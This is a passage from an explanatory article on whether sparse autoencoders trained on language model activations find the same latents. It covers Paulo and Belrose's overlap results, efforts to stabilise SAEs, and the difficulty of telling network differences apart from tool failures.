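With nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. So some latents are much more likely to recur than others. The most frequently active latents tended to be shared by all the SAEs.

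### Replies and remedies

The overlap depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, found that more than 90% of latents recurred. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with this penalty agree more than TopK SAEs. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding latents or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. Researchers can therefore increase the overlap, but perhaps only by accepting a coarser description.

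Paulo and Belrose blame the many local minima in the training loss. Unlike likelihood-equivalent models, two SAEs at different local minima may have different losses, so a better optimizer might lead both to the same solution. More data may not be enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

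Other researchers have tried to make SAEs more stable. According to Paulo and Belrose, Marks and co-workers improved TopK SAEs in 2024 by training two with different seeds and forcing them to align. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites the archetypal SAE, which Fel and co-workers proposed in 2025 to find stable concepts in vision models. But SAEs can also agree just because they started from the same seed.

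Balagansky and co-workers matched SAE latents between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 language models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that all the SAEs in the collection Balagansky's team used had started from the same random seed, which probably contributed to the match.

### Separating three kinds of failure

A mismatch between the latents of two SAEs doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying networks differ. Each of Paulo and Belrose's comparisons used SAEs trained on a single network, so it tested the consistency of SAEs rather than agreement between networks.

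| Failure | Example | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Networks learn different variables | One learns position and size, the other a and b | Compare the networks' features directly |
| Networks agree on variables that people don't use | Both learn a and b | Check whether the shared variables match human concepts |
| The tool misses variables that networks and people share | Both learn position and size, but the SAE reports a and b | Look for known concepts using labels |

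Copies of Pythia-160M match better after a rotation than coordinate by coordinate, which is good evidence that networks use partly different variables. SAEs could show whether the copies share features that are not visible in their raw coordinates. But if two SAEs trained on one network share only 42% of their latents, two networks with identical features would also show an overlap of about 42%. Researchers need this baseline to interpret the overlap between networks.

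The evidence on human concepts is mixed. Paulo and Belrose generated a verbal explanation for each latent and tested how well it predicted which passages would activate the latent. Half the passages activated the latent, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and latents shared by more SAEs tended to score higher. This suggests that the shared latents are easier for people to understand.

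But a variable can be easy to describe without being one that people use. One explanation that scored 0.91 covered definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, such as disclaimers and court documents. Most readers can follow this description, but few would have thought of the category themselves. The scores also can't show agreement on variables that people find hard to describe, because a low score could result from either an unfamiliar concept or a poor explanation.

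The evidence that SAEs miss readable variables is more direct. Some latents found by only one SAE had high scores, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, which scored 0.87. The other SAE was trained on the same activations, but its matched latent had a similarity of only 0.10, so that SAE missed a feature that people can understand.

Part of the mismatch may come from SAEs representing features at different levels of detail. One SAE might have a latent for all punctuation while another has separate latents for commas and full stops, and one-to-one matching would count most of these as unshared. A network may also store some features without a single correct set of directions. If it arranged the days of the week in a circle, for example, different SAEs could divide the circle differently and describe it equally well.

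A latent can also stay inactive where people would expect it to activate. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work on "absorption", in which a latent for words beginning with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific latent for that word activates instead. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they caution that the available test may not suit the layers they studied. Labels help to distinguish this failure from a concept missing from the network. If a linear probe trained on first-letter labels can predict the first letter of "lion" from the activations while the SAE's latent for L stays inactive, the network has the information but the latent fails to capture it.
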